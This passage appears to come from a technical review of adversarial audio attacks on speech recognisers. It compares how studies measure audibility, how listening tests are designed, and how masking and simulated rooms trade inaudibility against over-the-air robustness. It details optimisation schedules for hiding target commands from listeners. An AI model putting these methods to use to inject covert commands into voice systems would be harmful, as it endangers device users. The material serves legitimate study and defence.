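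### The measures that papers report

Once an attack is finished, researchers usually describe its audibility with one or more of the following measures.

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | Power of the original relative to the perturbation, over the whole clip | When the perturbation occurs, and at which frequencies |
| Segmental SNR | The SNR of each short frame, averaged in decibels | Frequency, and therefore most masking |
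| Mel-cepstral distance | Difference between the broad shapes of the two spectra, on a frequency scale that imitates hearing | Narrow tones, fine detail and masking |
| PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) | A predicted quality rating, up to 4.5, from an automatic comparison with the original | Sounds other than speech, and where in the clip the noise occurs |
| STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) | How closely the rise and fall of each frequency band follows the original, from 0 to 1 | Noise that people hear but that leaves the words clear |

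The two versions of SNR can differ widely. Suppose half of a clip is a word with an SNR of 40 dB and the other half is a pause with an SNR of 0 dB, and the perturbation is equally strong in both. The SNR of the whole clip is 37 dB, because the word supplies nearly all the signal power. The segmental SNR is 20 dB, which better reflects the audible noise in the pause. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence for speech recognition, used segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality and checked it with a graded listening test. Mel-based measures can also be used within the attack itself. In *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack*, Bonasera, Picek and colleagues used a distance between mel energies to keep their noise bursts unobtrusive.

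A masked perturbation can have a worse SNR than an unmasked one and still sound better. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* compared attacks with and without the masking penalty on the same 100 recordings, and both always produced the target phrase. With the penalty, the average SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the power, but PESQ rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The paper's explanation is that an attack without the penalty can spread a little energy over all frequencies, whereas the masked attack has to put more energy where the speech covers it. Ettenhofer's group also found that SNR did not match listeners' judgments.

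The same clips can also score much better on STOI than on PESQ. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), adversarial speech with an SNR of 27 dB had an almost perfect STOI of 0.97 but a PESQ of only 3.0, mainly because of a faint hiss between words. The gap was wider in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), where STOI was about 0.90 and PESQ about 1.7. A high STOI shows that people can still follow the speech, but they may also hear the perturbation. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports SNR along with newer measures related to STOI and PESQ.

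A listening test gives some support for using PESQ on speech. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), 14 people each rated 80 clips on a five-point scale, and their ratings correlated with PESQ at 0.90. However, the clips ranged from untouched originals to speech with added random noise, and ranking clips that differ so much in quality is easier than telling whether a perturbation is barely audible or inaudible.

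The measures did much worse on music. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar 18,000 altered clips were to the originals. The rank correlation between SNR and these ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best existing measure reached 0.35, or 0.44 when listeners instead chose the closer of two altered versions. The group's own model, designed to match human hearing more closely, reached 0.65 on the same kind of choice.

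But the alterations in that study only imitated attacks, and they included changes of pitch and speed. SNR compares the original and altered files sample by sample, so a slightly faster copy of a song is measured as mostly noise. This probably explains part of the low correlation.

### What listening tests ask

Playing a single clip and asking whether it contains any noise is closest to a real attack, because the victim has no clean copy to compare it with. Listeners who have to pick the original from a pair can listen for the difference, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Asking whether two clips are the same or different can reveal a change even if people can't tell which clip was altered. This design needs identical pairs as controls because people sometimes hear differences that aren't there. Qin's listeners reported a difference in 15% of identical pairs. In *On the robustness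 of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), each of the 35 participants heard 30 pairs, nine of them identical.

Graded tests measure how bad a clip sounds. In the common MUSHRA format, listeners score several versions side by side, including an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version. Vadillo and Santana note that MUSHRA is meant for moderate losses of quality, and that other tests exist for small losses, which are all an adversarial perturbation should cause.

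Whether an attack appears imperceptible can depend on what listeners are asked. When Qin's listeners heard clips one at a time, they called the group's quietest adversarial clips noisy about as often as clean ones, but when they heard the clips in pairs, they picked out the clean one 66% of the time. Vadillo and Santana's listeners identified the spoken command correctly in about 94% of clips, with nine mistakes on clean clips and four on perturbed ones. But they rated 65.5% of the clean clips as free or probably free of artificial noise, compared with 33% of the perturbed ones. People's ability to understand the words is therefore poor evidence that they can't hear the perturbation.

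Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 participants three questions, each giving more information about the clip than the last. The first asked whether anything sounded abnormal, and only this question tested whether participants heard the perturbation. The second told them that the clip contained a voice and asked for any words, and the third offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six clips, only one or two participants chose the right phrase, while random guessing would have produced about three. People could not make out the command in those clips even when it was among the choices.

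Practice helps listeners a little. Qin's participants judged 20 examples in a row and did about 3% better in the second half. Ettenhofer's group left the questions from which people learn what an attack sounds like until late in the survey. The other clips in a session can affect answers more than practice does. Qin's listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips, but in only 6% when the session also included obviously noisy attacks, probably because the clean clips sounded cleaner by comparison. A percentage for adversarial clips therefore means little without the percentage for clean clips from the same session.

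Listening equipment also varies between studies. Headphones keep out room noise and echo, which should make a faint perturbation easier to hear. Qin's group asked all participants to wear them. In Ettenhofer's survey, 64% of the 25 participants used headphones and the rest used loudspeakers, but the paper combines their results, so the size of the headphones' effect is unknown.

In one of the larger studies, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019, *SirenAttack*) had 200 native English speakers each listen to 20 clean and 20 adversarial recordings of one-word commands in a quiet place, with unlimited replays. Participants chose the word they heard from a list of ten. They recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the adversarial ones, and nobody heard the word the attacker wanted the model to output.

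Du's group also asked participants whether anything sounded abnormal. For the adversarial clips, 38.5% answered "a little noisy" and 10.5% "noisy", so about half noticed something. Attacks on this model had an average SNR of 22.4 dB, above the 20 dB that the paper cites as a music-industry minimum for imperceptible noise. The paper gives no noise ratings for the clean clips, so some of the noise may have been in the original recordings.

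When asked where the noise came from, only 7% of all participants blamed the recording itself, and the others who heard noise blamed the playback device or something else. Du and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy. The participants' answers support calling the perturbations inconspicuous, but not imperceptible, since some participants did hear noise.

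## Making a robust speech attack quieter by fine-tuning

In 2019, Qin and colleagues measured both the robustness and the perceptibility of speech perturbations in one study. They built perturbations that made a speech recogniser output whole sentences of their choosing in simulated rooms, then used masking to make those perturbations quieter and tested them again. Listeners preferred the quieter versions but still heard noise in most of them, and the success rate fell from 63% to at most 50%.

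### A masked perturbation that works only as a file

Qin's group began with an attack that did not account for room acoustics. They found it difficult to minimise the recogniser's loss and the masking penalty together from the start, because a search that begins with a large perturbation has to fool the recogniser while pushing a lot of sound below the masking threshold.

They therefore split the search into two stages. In the first, they set the masking penalty's weight, α, to zero and looked for any perturbation that produced the target sentence, cutting the amplitude limit by at least a fifth after each success. This stage is close to Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the second, they removed the amplitude limit, switched on the penalty and continued from the perturbation they had found. Because it was already small, they had much less of it left to hide.

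The best α differs from clip to clip and isn't known in advance, so the search adjusts it along the way. It raises α by 20% if the recogniser outputs the target sentence at a check every 20 steps, and lowers it by 20% if the recogniser fails to do so at a check every 50 steps. Ettenhofer and colleagues explain that the search settles near the largest α at which the attack still succeeds. Checking for failure less often gives the search time to recover before α is lowered and quietness is given less weight.

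With fixed checking times, a single lucky or unlucky check can change α. Ettenhofer's group later counted consecutive results instead, raising α after a short run of successes and lowering it only after 100 failures in a row. Schwarzer and colleagues describe the original procedure as a variant of Lagrangian dual descent, a standard method that adjusts a constraint's weight according to how well the current solution meets it. When they tried that method on speech-denoising models, it worked less well than cutting the perturbation back to the threshold after every step.

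Qin's group tested the masked attack on 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They gave each clip a target sentence about as long as the original, because fitting 20 words into a ten-word clip would be unrealistically hard. Lingvo, the recogniser under attack, transcribed all 1,000 clips as exactly their target sentences when it received the files directly. Listeners heard noise in 23% of the adversarial clips and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In simulated rooms, the attack's success rate was 0%.

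Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, rebuilt the masked attack for English and German versions of DeepSpeech. It succeeded in all 40 trials per language when the target was about as long as the original or half as long. When the target was 50% longer, it succeeded in 38 of 40 trials in English and 39 of 40 in German. They left out the room simulation, so their results confirm only that masking works on audio files.

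### Surviving an unknown room

For the robust attack, Qin's group assumed that the attacker doesn't know the room but knows what kind of room to expect. They generated 1,000 random rooms for training, varying the dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. They tested the attack on another 100 rooms drawn from the same distribution. They calculated each room's impulse response with the image source method, which treats every reflection as sound coming straight from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall.

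The search uses expectation over transformation, with a new random room at every step. Including the fine-tuning, it has four parts:

1. Find a perturbation that works in one random room. The amplitude limit starts high and shrinks after each success, ending at a value ε* that differs between clips.
2. Raise the limit to ε* + Δ, hold it there and continue with smaller steps. An attempt now counts as a success only if the recogniser outputs the target in all ten of a set of randomly drawn rooms.
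3. Add the masking penalty. Whenever the perturbation works in four out of ten random rooms, α rises, apparently by doubling. Otherwise it falls every 50 steps.
4. Reset α to a two-hundredth of its starting value in part 3 and continue. It now rises by only 20% at a time, and only when the perturbation works in eight out of ten rooms.

The attack needs the extra amplitude Δ because the perturbation from part 1 is roughly the smallest the search could find for a single room, and a perturbation usually has to be larger to work in ten rooms.

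Part 3 mainly makes the perturbation quieter, because its threshold of only four rooms lets α keep rising after the perturbation has lost much of its robustness. Part 4 starts with almost no masking pressure, so the perturbation can become louder again where that improves robustness. The published update rule for these two parts has no amplitude limit, so Δ affects where fine-tuning starts but does not cap the final perturbation.

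### Masking the clean recording instead of the echoed one

Qin's group saved a great deal of computation by calculating the masking threshold from the clean file, because that threshold stays the same throughout the search. The threshold of the echoed recording changes with each sampled room.

The shortcut rests on the convolution theorem. If X(k) and D(k) are the spectra of the recording and the perturbation at frequency k, and R(k) is that of the room's impulse response, then

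recording in the room = X(k) · R(k), perturbation in the room = D(k) · R(k).

Multiplying by the same factor adds the same number of decibels. Suppose the perturbation is at 38 dB, just under a threshold of 40 dB, and the room weakens all the frequencies involved by 6 dB. The perturbation falls to 32 dB and the threshold to 34 dB, so the perturbation stays hidden by the same 2 dB margin.

But if the room weakens a masking sound at a neighbouring frequency by 10 dB without weakening the perturbation, the masking threshold falls to about 30 dB and the perturbation exceeds it by 8 dB.

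The calculation also treats each 128-millisecond window separately, which is reasonable only if most of the room's response fits inside one window. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds, the sound level falls by 19 dB over one window, leaving about 1% of the energy. With a reverberation time of 1.2 seconds, nearly a quarter would remain.

Schwarzer's group avoided the shortcut by comparing the echoed perturbation itself with the threshold. This made the search much harder, because an attacker controls only the sound that leaves the loudspeaker and cannot directly trim the sound that arrives after the echoes. After each step, the group had to search for a perturbation whose echoed version would stay below the threshold.

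They also had an advantage over Qin's attacker, because they optimised each perturbation for a known room response. Even so, they had to relax their safety margin from 12 dB to 6 dB below the standard threshold, which made a slight crackling audible. The clean threshold is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the audible noise in Qin's robust attack.

### Success in the test rooms

Qin's group tested the robust attack on 100 LibriSpeech clips. In the table, a correct transcription matches the original sentence for clean speech and the attacker's target sentence for the attacks.

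| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Whole sentence correct | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0% | not reported |
| Masked attack, built for files only | 0% | not reported |
| Robust attack, Δ = 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust attack, Δ = 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Robust attack, Δ = 300, then fine-tuned | 49.65% | 22.98% |

In such rooms, Lingvo transcribed the robust attack as its full target sentence twice as often as it transcribed ordinary speech perfectly. This happened because the search had tuned the perturbation to survive echo, which ordinary speech is not tuned to do.

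The robust attack and clean speech have nearly equal word error rates, so the attack's errors must be concentrated in fewer sentences. If all the sentences were equally long, a failed robust attack would have had about 39% of its words wrong on average, compared with 22% for an imperfectly transcribed clean clip. The fine-tuned attack would have had about 46% wrong, so fine-tuning made failures somewhat worse as well as more common.

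The success rates are lower than expected from the search's criteria, which were success in ten out of ten rooms in part 2 and eight out of ten in part 4. But the search checks many sets of random rooms over thousands of steps, and some sets are easy by chance. A perturbation that works in half of all rooms will pass an eight-out-of-ten check about 5% of the time. Such chance passes could explain much of the gap, even if the attack has not adapted to the particular training rooms.

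### What the extra amplitude bought

Raising Δ from 300 to 400 increased the success rate by only 1.7 percentage points and lowered the word error rate by 0.6 points. Δ appears to be measured in 16-bit audio sample values, which range from about -32,768 to 32,768. Because Δ is added to ε*, the total amplitude limit grew by less than a third (2.5 dB).

That is a small increase, but the gain is also small compared with the uncertainty. With 100 clips, a success rate near 63% could be off by up to about ten percentage points, depending on how much the clips differ. The comparison would be more precise if both versions used the same clips and rooms, but the study gives no error margin for the difference.

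Qin's group write that a higher amplitude limit can always improve robustness further, but two settings this close together are weak evidence for "always". They report no separate listening results for Δ = 400, so readers can't tell how much more noticeable the extra amplitude was.

Schwarzer's group also found that loosening their masking limit made little difference to the attack in simulated rooms, although it did make the attack stronger when they fed perturbations directly to the denoising software. They are not sure why the results differed, but suggest that their search method may be responsible or that echo smooths out perturbations in a way that extra loudness can't easily overcome.

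### What listeners noticed

For the file-only attacks, Qin's group recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions. The group then repeated the same three tests with the robust perturbations. Each column of the table below shows results for one kind of adversarial clip.

| | Carlini and Wagner | Masked, file only | Robust | Robust, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise heard in the adversarial clip | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
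| Noise heard in clean clips in the same test | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Original correctly picked from a pair | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| Adversarial and clean clip judged different | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |
| Success rate in simulated rooms | 0% | 0% | 62.96% | 49.65% |

The file-only masked attack and the fine-tuned attack use the same masking penalty. Listeners reported noise only 4 percentage points more often than for clean clips with the file-only attack, but 77 points more often with the fine-tuned one. The main difference is that the fine-tuned perturbation also had to work in unknown rooms.

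After fine-tuning, the robust attack was about as noticeable as Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no masking and fails in every room. Listeners reported noise in more of the fine-tuned clips and picked out the original more often, but judged slightly fewer pairs to be different. The comparison is rough because the tests took place in different sessions.

When listeners compared the two robust versions directly, they said the fine-tuned one had less distortion 91% of the time. This is a much clearer improvement than the drop in noise reports from 100% to 83%. The noise question has only two answers, so a loud hiss and a faint one count the same. An attacker who must avoid all suspicion needs listeners to report no noise, which fine-tuning achieved in only 17% of cases. The direct comparison matters more to an attacker who hopes people will blame the noise on a poor recording.

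The listeners probably heard the clips without simulated echo, since they reported background noise in only 6% of the clean clips even though the question gave echo as an example of such noise. If so, the listening tests did not check whether a perturbation hidden under the clean recording stays hidden once a room has altered both.

### The exchange rate

Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 13.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the robust attack's original rate. It also reduced noise reports by 17 points, correct identification of the original by 8 points, and judgments that the clips were different by 24 points. For every 10 points of success lost, noise reports therefore fell by 13 points, but correct identifications fell by only 6.

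These rates depend on how Qin's group counted the clips on which fine-tuning failed. Fine-tuning worked for only 81% of the robust perturbations. The other 19% never fooled Lingvo in eight randomly chosen training rooms during the search.

The paper's text gives a success rate of "around 50%" when describing the 81%, which suggests that the 81% leaves out the remaining examples. But the caption of the results table refers to 100 examples. The appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy, and neither does Qin's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, which repeats both descriptions.

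If 49.65% covers only the 81 clips and the other 19 never work, the overall success rate is 40%. The cost of fine-tuning then rises to 22.7 points, and the exchange rates become much worse:

| Listeners' answers | Fall after fine-tuning | Fall per 10 points of success lost, if 49.65% covers all clips | The same, if overall success is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise | 17 points | 13 points | 7 points |
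| Picked the original | 8 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| Judged the clips different | 24 points | 18 points | 11 points |

The 40% figure is a lower bound, because a perturbation that fails the eight-room check may still work in some rooms. An attacker could also keep the noisier robust version for those 19 clips.

Leaving out the failures could also hide part of the drop in success rate for the clips that remain. If the 19 clips already had a lower success rate than the rest before fine-tuning, the other 81 must have started above 63%. In the extreme case where the 19 had never worked in any test room, the rate for the others would have been 78%, and fine-tuning would have lowered it by 28 points instead of 13.

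Qin's group also tested only one fine-tuned setting, which gives a single point on the trade-off between robustness and audibility. Changing the number of rooms in which the perturbation must succeed before α rises would produce other points, and some might offer a better balance.

A masked attack can be more robust than an unmasked one. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked a newer recogniser and raised the masking weight only when the attack worked in every one of more than 700 simulated rooms. Played through a real loudspeaker, the version without masking failed all ten times, while a masked version succeeded four times.

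But the masked version took 11.5 hours to generate, compared with one hour for the other, and had to pass the 700-room test again each time the masking weight rose. The extra optimisation alone could explain the improvement. The masked version still sounded noisy, and the number of steps needed grew exponentially with the weight, so Protopopov stopped before the perturbation became imperceptible.

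### From simulated rooms to real ones

Qin's group simulate echo but not the effects of a loudspeaker, a microphone or background noise. They acknowledge that their robust examples do not fully work over the air.

The attack was tested in new rooms, but they came from the same distribution as the training rooms. It would probably succeed less often if the attacker guessed the likely room size or reverberation time wrongly. The attack also needed full access to Lingvo, a 2019 recogniser whose word error rate on clean speech more than tripled in the simulated rooms. A recogniser that handles echo better might be harder to fool, or it might be easier because its behaviour would vary less between rooms. Tests on one model can't show which.

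In the dissertation, Qin proposes using impulse responses measured in real rooms, which would add some of the missing loudspeaker and microphone effects to the search.

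## Optimising robustness and audibility together

Qin's group first made their perturbations robust, then made them quieter. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), Joseph Szurley and Zico Kolter instead put both goals into one loss function and optimised for them together from the first step.

A single loss might find better compromises than a staged search. In a staged search, fine-tuning starts from a loud perturbation and changes it in small steps, so it tends to stay near that perturbation even if a quieter one elsewhere would work just as well. But a combined search may never succeed, which is why Qin and colleagues resorted to stages.

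### A weight between attack and audibility

Szurley and Kolter minimise

w · L_attack + (1 − w) · L_masking.

L_attack measures how far the recogniser is from producing the target phrase, and L_masking measures how audible the perturbation is. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the attack ignores audibility. The paper calls this weight α, but a higher value puts less emphasis on masking, the reverse of Qin's α. A separate limit caps the perturbation's total energy.

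The weight sets an exchange rate between the two losses. With w = 0.8, the search accepts up to four extra units of masking loss to remove one unit of attack loss, because the attack loss is weighted 0.8 and the masking loss 0.2. With w = 0.4, it accepts only two-thirds of a unit. The two losses have unrelated units, so w = 0.8 doesn't make the attack four times as important as sound quality in any sense a listener would recognise.

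Earlier masked attacks were unstable because the search had to work backwards through a frequency analysis at every step. Szurley and Kolter avoid this by calculating the masking weights once, from the original recording, and rewriting the penalty so that it applies directly to the audio samples. The resulting penalty is convex and lowest when the added sound is silent, so it is easy to minimise on its own, and any difficulty in the optimisation comes from the recogniser.

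They tested different values of the weight w on recordings given to DeepSpeech as files, with "open the door" as the target. Lowering w from 1 to 0.8 improved the predicted sound quality without causing any failures. At w = 0.4, the PESQ score was close to its maximum of 4.5, and the first transcription errors appeared at w = 0.3.

Quality therefore seems to improve over most of the range without lowering the success rate. However, the attack can become less robust even while its success rate stays at 100%. A perturbation that barely produces the target phrase when the file is fed directly to the recogniser may fail after a slight echo. Playing versions with different weights through a loudspeaker would have shown whether this happens, but the paper reports no such comparison.

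The loudspeaker tests the paper does report took place in an anechoic chamber, using perturbations optimised over simulated rooms. In one test, one loudspeaker played the original recording and another, 10 cm away, played the perturbation, with the microphone 15 cm from them. DeepSpeech produced the exact target in three of four trials when it used a language model to correct unlikely words. For a single loudspeaker at moderate volume, the paper gives average word error rates of 3 and 4 without a unit, so it is unclear how well that attack worked. Schönherr and colleagues object that an anechoic chamber removes the echoes that make real rooms difficult.

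### What a weighted sum can find

Every true minimum of the weighted sum lies on the trade-off frontier, because any perturbation that did better on one loss without doing worse on the other would have a lower sum. Changing the weight moves the attacker along the frontier.

However, minimising a weighted sum of the losses may miss some points on the frontier. Suppose only three perturbations exist, with attack and masking losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). If the weights add up to 1, the balanced perturbation always has a sum of 6, while at least one of the extremes has a sum of 5 or less. The search therefore never picks the balanced perturbation, although neither extreme beats it on both losses. An attacker could still find it by limiting the masking loss to 7 and minimising the attack loss within that limit.

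Neural networks can produce frontiers with dents like this one, and a search can also stop before it reaches the minimum. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) examined how much such problems matter when one network learns several tasks. The researchers trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using a range of fixed weights for the two languages. They also tried five more elaborate algorithms, most of which adjust the weights or gradients during training. The results of all five fell on the curve traced by the fixed weights.

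Training a translator differs from attacking a recogniser, but the result suggests that attacks that adjust their masking weight automatically don't necessarily reach better compromises than attacks with the right fixed weight. The automatic adjustment does spare the attacker some guesswork.

Finding the right weight can be hard when the losses have very different scales. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) optimised one perturbation both to garble the transcript of any recording and to make speaker recognition systems identify the voice as a chosen person's. Its masking penalty had almost no effect at a weight of 0.003. Removing it lowered the SNR by less than 0.1 dB and raised the success rate against speech recognition from 85.6% to 86.0%.

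Giving the masking term in the loss function more weight improved the predicted sound quality but sharply reduced the success rate. Sun and colleagues settled for a perturbation with about five times the power of the speech, so an attack optimised with a masking term is not necessarily quiet.

### Four variants of one attack

In 2023, Ettenhofer and colleagues ran a more informative test that switched robustness and masking on and off separately. They attacked a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit using 50 LibriSpeech clips and four target phrases of four to nine words. The baseline attack penalised the perturbation's overall size. The robust version added simulated rooms, the masked version replaced the size penalty with a masking penalty, and the combined version did both.

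At each step, the robust and combined searches add faint noise and make eight copies of the clip, each with its own simulated room. They also randomly delay each copy, so the perturbation can't depend on exactly where the recogniser's frames begin. A neural network generates the room responses quickly enough to supply new ones at every step. At the end, each search keeps the least audible of the perturbations that worked in the most rooms.

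| | Baseline | Robust | Masked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that found the target phrase | 94.5% | 71.5% | 95.5% | 76.5% |
| Word error rate in simulated rooms | 100% | 36.54% | 100% | 26.44% |
| SNR | 22.74 dB | 15.64 dB | 7.06 dB | 3.60 dB |
| Rated clean by listeners (originals: 82%) | 14% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Average quality rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.58 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 2.56 |

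The masked perturbation had about 37 times the power of the baseline, yet listeners clearly preferred it. They judged audio containing it identical to the original in 44% of comparisons, against 0% for the baseline and 90% when both clips were the original.

The combined attack also did better than the robust one on both goals, with a lower word error rate and a better quality rank. The published word error rates appear to count each failed search as 100%. For the shortest phrase, "Please open the door", the robust attack's rate was 10.67% among successful searches and 12.46% overall, exactly as this method would give. Without the failed searches, the average across all four phrases is about 11% for the robust attack and 4% for the combined one.

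Ettenhofer's group suggest that the masking penalty makes the search easier than a size penalty does. This may be because the masking penalty allows more power, which a size penalty would have discouraged. Based on the SNR figures, the combined perturbation had 16 times the power of the robust one, and this extra power probably explains much of the combined perturbation's robustness.

The evidence that the combined attack sounds better comes mainly from the rankings. Each of the 25 participants rated two clips of each version as clean or not, so each version received 50 ratings, and the 2% and 6% in the table represent one rating and three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. No participant judged the combined version identical to the original.

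The single-loss searches also had more trouble converging when rooms were added. The share that failed rose from about 5% to between 23% and 29%, and about half failed for the hardest phrase. Adding masking slightly reduced the failures in both cases. The experiment didn't include a staged attack, so it can't show whether a single loss works better than Qin's fine-tuning.

### The same attacks in a real office

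Ettenhofer's group then played each file ten times in a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone. The average word error rate was at least 94.8% for every version, and no playback produced an exact target phrase.

The paper's table of office results seems to have two columns swapped. It gives error rates of 94.80% for the masked attack and 99.95% for the robust one, but two other tables give 94.80% for the robust attack, and the text also presents this figure as the result of training with simulated rooms. If so, the robust attack (94.80%) did slightly better than the combined one (97.40%). Its error rate rose to 97.64% at 2 metres and 99.04% at 3 metres.

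The abstract by Ettenhofer and colleagues also needs careful reading, because the results only partly support its claim that masking improved the SNR at the cost of a higher word error rate. In the simulated tests, masking made the SNR much worse and lowered the combined attack's word error rate. Only the corrected office results support the claim of a higher word error rate, and they do not support the SNR claim.

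Too little variety in the simulated rooms is unlikely to explain the failure in the office. Robust perturbations optimised with a fixed set of 32 room responses produced the exact target in 14% to 18% of simulated tests. The rate was 46% to 48% with 128 responses and 86% with new responses at every step. Using many positions in one room worked almost as well as using many different rooms. None of these versions produced the exact target in the office. Ettenhofer's group suspect that the simulation lacked some effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

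Matching the simulation to the office helped. The original simulated rooms had reverberation times between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The researchers didn't know the office's reverberation time, so they tested narrower ranges on the shortest phrase only. The best range, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, lowered the word error rate to 74.82% and raised the success rate to 8.4%.

That is about 42 successes in 500 playbacks, and 20 of them came from just two clips that worked every time. The researchers also chose the range based on its results in the same office, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Schönherr and colleagues, by contrast, found that adapting the attack to the room made it less reliable.

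### When masking appears to increase robustness

In Protopopov's over-the-air tests against the recogniser Wav2Vec2, the attack with a masking weight of 0.15 succeeded in four of ten playbacks, while the unmasked version succeeded in none. Protopopov had expected masking to make the attack less reliable.

If masking made no difference, a gap this large would still occur in about 9% of such experiments. All ten playbacks of each version used the same recording, so they provide little evidence of how the method would do on other recordings.

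Protopopov repeated the comparison with one part of the simulation missing each time, which makes pure chance less likely as an explanation:

| Simulation used | Success rate without and with masking | Word error rate | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% → 40% | 44% → 9% | 1.0 → 11.5 |
| No loudspeaker or microphone filter | 0% → 20% | 45% → 20% | 1.4 → 8.2 |
| No random time shifts | 0% → 10% | 83% → 24% | 0.5 → 5.0 |
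| No rooms | 0% → 0% | 86% → 87% | 0.3 → 1.1 |

The extra optimisation that masking required is still a likely explanation. The random time shifts changed at every step, so the masked attack faced new conditions each time it repeated the room test, while the unmasked attack had to pass the test only once.

Without simulated rooms, masking brought no improvement. This fits the idea that the gain came from extra optimisation against the rooms, although the search without rooms was also much shorter than the others. A fair test would also run the unmasked attack for 11.5 hours, or require it to pass the room test the same number of times.

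Greater power is another possible explanation. Masking allowed a much more powerful perturbation in Ettenhofer's experiment and may have done so here, but Protopopov reports no SNR. Protopopov also ran no formal listening test, and the weight was 0.15, far below the planned 1.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, found a similar benefit from a different penalty. Their attack alters a neural network's internal description of the speech, then turns it back into sound with a second network called a vocoder. The penalty discourages rapid jumps in the description and unusual amounts of high-frequency sound. Removing the penalty made the attack weaker and the audio worse.

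Liao and colleagues think that the penalty guides the search towards speech-like changes, which the vocoder can reproduce well. Once the penalty was in place, raising its weight generally improved the sound and gradually weakened the attack.

At the chosen weight, ten volunteers couldn't tell the adversarial clip from the original in 86% of pairs. When the researchers played adversarial clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech. These rates measure errors against the original words, so a higher rate means a better attack.

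This attack combines robustness and sound quality much better than Ettenhofer's or Protopopov's. But it is untargeted, so any wrong words count as success, which is far easier than producing a chosen sentence. The loudspeaker test also covered only three speakers and one indoor setting.

### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Changing a weight in the loss function or allowing a louder perturbation trades robustness against inaudibility, moving the attack along its frontier. A better method moves the frontier itself and can make the attack both more robust and less audible. Qin's fine-tuning made the attack less noticeable but also less successful, which looks like movement along a frontier. Ettenhofer's combined attack did better than the robust one both in simulated rooms and in the quality rankings, which suggests that the masking penalty moved the frontier.

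Whether an attack moves the frontier can depend on how perceptibility is measured. Judged by SNR, Ettenhofer's combined attack only gains robustness by using a stronger perturbation. But it does better on both robustness and the listeners' rankings, which matter more to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

Comparing attacks at a single setting can also mislead. In tests on digital images, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* found that a basic attack produced cleaner-looking images than stronger attacks at ε = 16, but succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks could match that success rate with much smaller perturbations, and then scored better on image quality.

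The paper therefore compared whole curves, varying ε from 2 to 32 with and without a penalty on the largest pixel change. For one widely used attack, the curve with the penalty was better throughout the range, whereas merely weakening the attack would have kept it on the old curve. At ε = 16, a moderate penalty weight improved image quality and slightly raised the success rate, from 42.86% to 44.19%, but a very large weight made the attack collapse. Protopopov's result could be the early part of a similar pattern, but two weights are too few to tell.

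More computation can improve a trade-off if the attacker uses it well. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, the elaborate balancing algorithms cut training speed by more than half without improving the trade-off between languages. Deeper models that trained about as slowly did better on both languages. An attacker might similarly use a longer search or more varied rooms, as in Ettenhofer's simulations. But Ettenhofer reports no SNR or listening results for the different room sets, so the more robust perturbations may also have been louder.

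Better methods can make a perturbation both more robust and less audible, but only up to a point. For a given recogniser, range of rooms and listener, some perturbations balance the two as well as any method could, and any further gain in robustness always makes them more audible. Knowing more about the room can shift this limit, because the perturbation then has to work under fewer conditions. Ettenhofer's narrower range of reverberation times gave the attack this advantage in one office, but a perturbation optimised that way may work less well in rooms outside the range.

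## What real loudspeakers and rooms do to the trade-off

Ettenhofer's perturbations produced many exact target sentences in simulated rooms and very few in an office. Between 2018 and 2020, four other groups got targeted attacks to work through real loudspeakers, usually with perturbations that people could hear. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in songs, and Yakura and Sakuma hid short phrases in music. Schönherr and colleagues (Imperio) and Chen and colleagues (Metamorph) then tried to attack recognisers in rooms they had never measured.

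All four were white-box attacks. They differ in so much else that their success rates don't show which method is best.

| | Recogniser | What the search simulated | Test room | Distance | Playbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Random noise | One large meeting room | 1.5 m | Not reported |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | Measured room responses, noise, a limited frequency range | One meeting room | 0.5 m | 10 per version |
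| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Computer-generated rooms | A laboratory with adjustable echo, then three other rooms | About 3 m, and 1 to 6 m in one test | 5 per clip |
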